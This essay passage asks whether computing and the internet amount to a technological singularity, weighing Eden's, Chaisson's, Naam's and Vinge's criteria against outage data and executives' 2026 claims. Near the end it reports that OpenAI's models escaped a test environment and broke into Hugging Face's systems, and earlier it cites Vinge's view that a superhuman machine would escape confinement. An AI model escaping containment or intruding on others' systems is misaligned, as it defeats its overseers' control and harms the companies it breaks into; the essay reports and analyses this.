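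Asking prices also have no upper limit. A person with an income of $30,000 can ask for $100,000 to give up email, but could not pay that much to keep it. The answers are useful for comparing services, but this makes them unreliable as estimates of how much poorer a country would be without those services.

### From short failures to a permanent loss

Short failures make the permanent loss of a technology look worse than it would be, because people have no time to adapt. In the first hours of the Rogers failure, staff could not phone one another because they had no spare SIM cards. Rogers has since given its crisis teams backup connections from other companies and built a separate network for repairs. A society that lost mobile phones permanently would also reopen telephone exchanges, move staff closer together and change its working hours, which would not make sense during a failure that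 might end the next day.

They also understate the loss, because people can use up existing supplies and get help from systems that still work. A supermarket whose ordering system fails for a day can sell what is on the shelves, but after a month the shelves would be empty. Rogers' customers could borrow a neighbour's phone on another network, and Change's customers could borrow money. These fallbacks rely on the rest of the computerised economy, which would not be available if every computer stopped.

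Multiplying the estimated $7 billion cost of a day without Microsoft email by 365 gives about $2.6 trillion, roughly 2% of the world's yearly output. This would greatly overstate the yearly cost of losing Microsoft's service, because most users would move to another email provider within weeks. But it could greatly understate the cost of losing all email and everything that could replace it, and there is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out.

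Most of these failures removed a single supplier, so they most clearly show dependence on that supplier. Hospitals needed some way to send bills electronically, but many managed without Change Healthcare once they had connected to a competitor. Concentration in a few companies makes failures larger, but regulators could reduce it without reducing the use of computers, so it is a separate problem from dependence on computing.

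There is strong evidence that modern societies need working computers from hour to hour. Failures in very different systems stopped payments, flights, emergency calls and medical care within minutes or days, and the backups often relied on the part that had failed. There is much less evidence about longer losses. Kashmir went about 18 months without high-speed mobile internet, which seriously harmed its businesses and students. But its people still had electricity, phones for most of that time, and food and fuel from a country whose computers were working.

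## What would set a true singularity apart

From 2009 the computer scientist Amnon Eden organised conference sessions, and later a book of essays, to find out what people mean by a technological singularity. The accounts disagreed about its causes, its date and whether there had been others before it. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, nonetheless found three features in every careful account and put them in a formula:

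Singularity = acceleration + discontinuity + superintelligence

Acceleration means that some quantity, such as intelligence, computing per dollar or economic output, grows ever faster. Superintelligence means minds so far beyond human ones that IQ scores become meaningless. Discontinuity means a turning point in history, which might take a few hours or several decades. Eden compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, which hides whatever lies inside and lets nothing back out. His discontinuity is a change after which people cannot go back and whose aftermath they cannot foresee, rather than simply a jump in a measured quantity.

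Eden drew the formula from writers' accounts of an event they expected by the middle of this century, not from past transitions such as farming or industry.

### Chaisson's many singularities

According to Eden, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity. In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, Chaisson (2012) measures the complexity of anything from a star to a society by the energy that flows through each kilogram of it. The table converts his figures to watts per kilogram. For societies, he divides energy use by the weight of the people alone, without their buildings and machines.

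| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| The sun | 0.0002 |
| Hunter-gatherers, about 300,000 years ago | 3 |
| ENIAC, 1940s | 6 |
| Farmers, about 10,000 years ago | 10 |
| Human brain | 15 |
| Laptop, about 2010 | 28 |
| Industrial society, about 200 years ago | 50 |
| Most developed countries, about 2010 | 200 |
| Boeing 747 | 2,700 |

Chaisson sees a single rising curve with many milestones, including the origin of life, many-celled organisms and language, and he is willing to call each of them a singularity. He thinks a technological singularity is near but sees no reason to consider it more important than the others. If he is right, computing could be at most one singularity among scores.

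His own figures suggest that some milestones matter more than others. Energy use per kilogram rose about threefold from hunter-gatherers to farmers, fivefold from farmers to industrial society, and fourfold after that. These increases are similar in size, but they took about 290,000, 9,800 and 200 years, so the doubling time fell from roughly 170,000 years to 4,200 and then to 100. Four points are too few to show whether the pace changed abruptly or continuously.

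Chaisson's measure, the flow of energy per kilogram, reveals little about computing. It rose only about fourfold from ENIAC to the laptop, and it is nearly a hundred times higher for an airliner than for a laptop. Chaisson concludes that advanced aircraft are more complex than computers. But a chip that does the same calculations with half the power scores half as high, so the measure can't show whether machines have begun to outthink people. Chaisson proposes it as a measure of complexity, not necessarily of intelligence.

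### Whether superintelligence is enough

Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential, but it is the hardest of Eden's terms to measure. Raw computing power is a poor guide. Nordhaus put the capacity of the human brain at around 10¹⁸ operations a second, and Frontier, an American supercomputer, passed that speed in 2022, but this did not make it intelligent. Comparing machines with the best people in each field would be better, though someone would have to decide which fields count.

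It is also unclear whether superintelligence would be enough for a singularity. According to Vinge, the engineer Eric Drexler believed that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results only after examining them. If so, superintelligence could exist while most of life went on as before. Vinge thought confinement would fail because a machine that thinks a million times faster than the people confining it would eventually find a way out.

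### Multiplying human thought or replacing it

Nordhaus makes a different distinction, between earlier inventions such as steam, electricity and internet shopping, which multiply what people can do, and a singularity, which would replace human intelligence. In his example, cutting an aircraft's pilots from two to one doubles output per pilot, but cutting them from one to none, as in a drone, makes it infinite.

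Removing the last pilot from a flight makes output per worker infinite only if pilots are the only workers counted. Suppose a flight needs two pilots and eight other workers, such as mechanics and air traffic controllers. Removing the first pilot raises output per worker by 11%, and removing the second raises it by another 12.5%. The large change comes only when machines can do the work of the last person the flight depends on.

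New kinds of work can also appear while machines take over the old ones. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe a race between automation and the invention of tasks that people do better. Nordhaus accepts that this describes the past, but argues that superintelligent machines would win the race because they would take over the work of automating jobs. In 2017, he gave writing code in the programming language Julia as an example of a new human task. Less than a decade later, AI agents write software too.

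Economists could measure how much human thought machines have replaced by counting the tasks that still need a person and checking whether such tasks appear faster than they disappear. By this standard, computing has replaced some human thought. Machines took over arithmetic and telephone switching almost completely, but people moved to other work, including programming the machines.

Unlimited growth in Nordhaus's model requires replacement, and replacement is enough to produce it only if it extends to nearly all work. Not every kind of singularity requires replacement, however. Eden points out that the word covers two very different scenarios. In one, artificial minds surpass people. In the other, people merge with technology and become superintelligent themselves, which would multiply human thought rather than replace it.

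### Machines that design machines

Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that improve their successors without waiting for people. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, calls this a threshold that people can in principle check, because a system either does this or it doesn't, though in practice there are many stages in between. Researchers could usefully measure the time between one generation of machines and the next while the amount of human research stays the same. If the machines can improve their successors without people, that time should not depend on how many researchers a company employs.

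In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science fiction writer Ramez Naam uses the chip maker Intel to argue that computing has not met this criterion, even though computers have helped to design better computers for decades. Intel used tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores to design better processors and design software. The new processors then ran the software that helped to design the next ones. Naam considers such a company far more intelligent than any individual. Yet the time it took for chips to double in power stayed roughly constant, so the loop produced steady progress rather than a runaway.

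The loop also needed more and more people. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Better computers helped those researchers, but not enough to offset the growing difficulty of the work.

Naam also explains why a loop without people might slow down. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, and a team builds a machine twice as intelligent as the whole team. The machine can solve a problem twice as hard as the team could, so it can design a successor √2 times as intelligent as itself, a gain of about 41%. That successor can achieve a gain of only 19%, the next one 9%, and so on. All the later gains together only double the first machine's intelligence.

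The result depends on how steeply the difficulty rises. If it rises as intelligence to the power p, and r is the first machine's advantage over its designers, the later gains multiply its intelligence by r^(1/(p − 1)) in total, provided p is greater than 1. The table starts with a team whose intelligence is 1 and a first machine whose intelligence is 2:

| Power p | First machine | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Limit |
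|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 1.25 | 2 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 7.7 | 10.3 | 32 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | none |
| 0.8 | 2 | 4.8 | 14 | 54 | 295 | none |

Self-improvement without people is therefore not enough for a runaway, since it soon levels off if the power is 2. But nobody has measured the power. Naam takes the figure of 2 from computer models of molecules, where it describes the fastest and least accurate methods, and designing minds may be easier or harder. His calculation also leaves out copying. If a company can run a million copies of the first machine, its design team grows a millionfold even if no member becomes more intelligent.

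Chess offers some evidence on how computing power turns into ability. In a post for Princeton CITP, Felten observed that the ratings of chess programs rose in a straight line for more than 30 years while computing power and the programs' efficiency grew exponentially. He suggested that designing better machines might be like chess, in which case each generation would bring only a modest gain. But a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the time, which is odds of 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies those odds by 1.8. A straight-line rise in ratings is therefore exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and it is unclear whether ratings or odds better represent intelligence.

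Intel's record is good evidence that computing did not set off an intelligence explosion. It is weaker evidence about the future, because Intel's feedback loop always depended on people and factories, which could not speed up along with the chips.

### Growth, foresight and the way back

Hanson and Nordhaus look for a lasting rise in economic growth, since output reflects the effects of technology on almost everything people make, and governments already measure it. Hanson treats such a rise as enough to make a singularity, so he counts farming and industry as singularities. A singularity in Vinge's sense doesn't require one, because he listed human extinction among the possible results, and extinction would end economic growth.

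Vinge proposed the prediction horizon because people cannot foresee what minds greater than their own will do. In a 1995 interview quoted by Elon University, he described events after the singularity as "completely unknowable". Historians could test for such a horizon by checking how many years ahead forecasts from 1900, 1950 and 2000 remained accurate. A sudden fall would be evidence of a horizon.

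A horizon beyond which forecasts fail is not enough to identify a singularity, since a war or an epidemic can also ruin forecasts. The horizon also need not exist for everyone. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, considered the possibility that people who steadily increase their own intelligence would find the singularity as easy to navigate as past technological revolutions, and that only those who stayed behind would face a horizon.

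Irreversibility appears in Kurzweil's definition and in Eden's "point of no return". It also fits Ulam's phrase about human affairs that "could not continue", because a change that people could undo at will would only be an interruption. Irreversibility is therefore a reasonable necessary condition for a singularity. One can measure it by estimating how much people would lose by going back, but a large loss is not enough to make a change a singularity, as the example of synthetic fertiliser shows.

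Accelerating progress is neither sufficient nor necessary for a singularity. Transistors became cheaper at an exponential rate for decades while most people's lives changed gradually. And even when progress is slow, a research group could build the machine that starts a singularity.

### Five technologies compared

The table applies these criteria to five technologies. It splits Eden's discontinuity into a measured break, a prediction horizon and irreversibility. The last column covers computers and the internet up to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

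| Criterion | Farming | Printing | Industry | Electricity | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster technical change | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Measured break in a trend | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Superintelligence | No | No | No | No | Disputed |
| Replacement of human thought | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Self-improvement without people | No | No | No | No | No |
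| Lasting rise in economic growth | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Prediction horizon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Irreversibility | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |

Several of these entries are debatable. Computing gets only "partly", despite a very clear break in the cost of calculation in the 1940s, because no comparable break followed in the economy as a whole. Electricity gets "partly" for lasting growth because American productivity grew quickly for about fifty years and then slowed. A stricter judge would change that entry to "no".

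Industry arguably replaced a little human thought. The Jacquard loom of 1804 read its patterns from punched cards, so an assistant no longer had to choose and lift the threads for each row. If markets and bureaucracies count as minds, as in the defence of Shalizi's checklist, industry arguably involved superintelligence too.

The "yes" for farming's prediction horizon is an inference, because no forecasts survive from the people who planted the first crops. They are unlikely to have expected cities and taxes. Developments in electricity were easier to foresee. For example, the physicist William Crookes described wireless telegraphy in 1892, a few years before Guglielmo Marconi sent his first signals.

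Whether a change is irreversible depends on how much loss people would accept to undo it. Without farming, nearly all of humanity would starve. People who lost printing could still copy texts by hand, though they would make far fewer copies. A society that lost electricity or computers could probably rebuild an older kind of industry after a dangerous transition.

Farming and industry each meet five of the eight criteria, and computing meets none of them fully. But computing is the only one of the five candidates that can seriously be said to have replaced thought. It is therefore a weak candidate if a singularity is a transformation of society, but the best one if a singularity concerns minds.

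### Could the network be a superhuman mind?

The case for treating computing as a superintelligence rests on one of Vinge's routes to the singularity, which he called the Internet Scenario in an article for IEEE Spectrum. As quoted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, it requires that humanity and its networks, computers and databases become "sufficiently effective to be considered a superhuman being". No single machine in the network has to be intelligent. The wording is looser than in Vinge's (2005) talk, where the question was whether the internet would attain "unquestioned life and intelligence".

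The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen has made the fullest case that such a being could emerge. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, he defines the global brain as the intelligent network formed by all people and the computers, stores of knowledge and links that connect them. It makes decisions, solves problems, learns new connections and discovers ideas. Nobody controls it, because its intelligence comes from the interactions between its parts, just as a brain's intelligence comes from the interactions between its neurons.

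A collaboration among mathematicians shows what he has in mind. In 2009 Timothy Gowers used his blog to invite anyone to help find a new proof of a difficult theorem. Over 37 days, 27 people posted about 800 comments, building on one another's ideas, and found one. No participant had planned the proof, but other mathematicians could follow it, so the group had worked quickly without producing ideas beyond human understanding.

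A larger group did not do as well against a single expert. In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who discussed and voted on each move. Kasparov won after four months, though he said it had taken enormous effort. If the group had amounted to a superhuman being, it should not have lost to him.

Even after the web had spread, Heylighen and other supporters of the global brain theory described the brain's completion as a future event. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* expects the speed of innovation to become practically infinite within half a century, and treats the acceleration as a sign of a coming "metasystem transition", in which separate units join to form a new, higher level of organisation, as single cells did when they formed many-celled bodies. *The Global Brain FAQ* says the network will need new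 technologies to work at a higher level of intelligence instead of merely storing and transmitting data.

Setting the threshold is also a problem. In the 2005 talk, Vinge wrote that humanity as a whole is "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". A medieval kingdom also knew more than any of its subjects. If that is enough, superhuman beings are as old as organised societies and predate the internet. For the Internet Scenario to mark a turning point, connected people must outperform unconnected people by a wide margin.

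In his notes from 2010, Vinge wrote that the most recent event comparable to the singularity was the rise of humans within the animal kingdom. He did not count farming or industry, because the most intelligent beings after them were still human. His 1993 essay explains the comparison. Animals adapt mainly through natural selection, which tests each possibility on living bodies over many generations. People can try out possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He later added that the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex animals appeared about half a billion years ago, might be an even closer match, because many kinds of mind could now appear at once.

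The internet has not made problem-solving anywhere near thousands of times faster. Covid-19 vaccines are among the best examples of a speed-up. Chinese scientists put the virus's genome online in January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later. Regulators authorised the vaccine in December, after eleven months of trials and manufacturing. The previous record was about four years, for a mumps vaccine in the 1960s. The internet delivered the genome almost instantly, but developing the vaccine was only about four times as fast, and new vaccine technology and public money account for much of that gain.

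In 2010 Vinge described the combination of people and the cloud as "evidence of radical intellectual change" in human culture, but he still placed the singularity in the future.

### Are the criteria designed to exclude the past?

Someone who argues that singularities have already happened could object that these tests rule them out by definition. If a singularity requires superintelligence, no event in human history can qualify, and asking whether one has already happened is pointless. The objection is partly justified for Eden's formula, since he based it on accounts of a future event.

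The objection that the criteria were designed to exclude the internet has less force against the criteria as a whole. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, before ARPANET existed, so he can't have intended to exclude the internet. Vinge included computer networks among the possible routes to a singularity. His standard also fits at least one past event, the rise of humans, which gave the world minds that other animals could neither predict nor control. Farming and industrialization meet the criteria of growth, irreversibility and the prediction horizon.

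Dropping the disputed criterion, superintelligence, would not put computing ahead of farming and industry either. They would still meet five of the remaining seven criteria, and computing would still fully meet none. Computing would rank above them only if replacing human thought counted for more than everything else, and by 2022 it had only partly met even that criterion.

A related complaint is that people raise the standard whenever machines meet it. Naam notes that people once thought a machine would need to be sentient to play chess, prove theorems or recognise speech, and then found that none of these required sentience. The best way to avoid shifting the standard is to choose the measurements before the results come in, as the Stanford tracker does for economic growth.

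### The claims of 2026

In 2026 several leaders of AI companies began to speak of the singularity in the present tense. Shivam sets out the order of events. In March Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said he believed machines had in effect already reached general human-level intelligence. On 20 May Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity". On 22 July Elon Musk wrote on X, "We are in the Singularity". Three days later Sam Altman of OpenAI said much the same on the Relentless podcast. Many news organisations reported his remark, including ABC News in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026).

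These are different claims. Huang was talking about how intelligent machines are, and they can reach the human level without setting off an intelligence explosion. He later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. Hassabis's reference to foothills places the singularity in the future. Only Musk and Altman said the singularity had begun, and the scientist Gary Marcus objected that none of the executives had defined their terms.

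Altman had been more precise in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. According to Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026), he argued that humanity had already passed the event horizon and that change would come gradually as AI took over more research and programming. He described a "larval version" of self-improvement, distinct from a system that updates its own code with complete autonomy, so by his account people were still part of the process.

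Altman spoke days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Week quotes two University of Sydney professors, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, who called this a security failure, not a sign of emerging superintelligence. The incident shows that people can temporarily lose control of AI agents, but they can also lose control of a computer worm, which no one considers a singularity.

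The most important question is how far AI research still depends on people. Khaleej Times reports that, according to several researchers, current models still rely on people for their goals, computing infrastructure and training methods. If they are right, people were still part of the loop in July 2026. Robert Szczerba, a technology executive quoted in The Week, thinks Altman may be right that a gentler change is under way, but sees "no evidence" of a runaway cycle beyond human control.

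Automating only part of the research limits how much it can speed up. If AI agents did half of every project instantly, the other half would take as long as before, so research would go only twice as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and the human limit would disappear only at 100%. The same rule applies to Nordhaus's pilots.

AI does better on some of the other criteria. It replaces more human thought than earlier computing did, and it has surpassed people in parts of mathematics and programming, but superintelligence would require surpassing them in practically every field. Riemer and Peter argue that there is "no single ladder" for people and machines to climb, and that AI greatly exceeds people at some tasks while failing at others that a child can do. Economic growth has also stayed within its earlier range.

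The philosopher Nick Bostrom told Business Insider, in remarks quoted by The Week, that people might cross into the singularity without noticing, as an astronaut might cross the event horizon of a large black hole. That would make it hard to tell now whether one has begun. He saw the "first stirrings" of self-improvement in current AI, but thought it lacked the ability to keep learning, and compared using it to working with a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day.

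If Bostrom is right, the lack of visible upheaval does not prove Altman and Musk wrong, but it doesn't support their claim either, since life would seem just as normal if no singularity had begun. Better evidence of a singularity would be several generations of AI arriving at shorter and shorter intervals while the number of human researchers stays the same or falls. Even then, the singularity would date from the 2020s. The internet would have been part of the preparation, since it supplied much of the text the models learned from.
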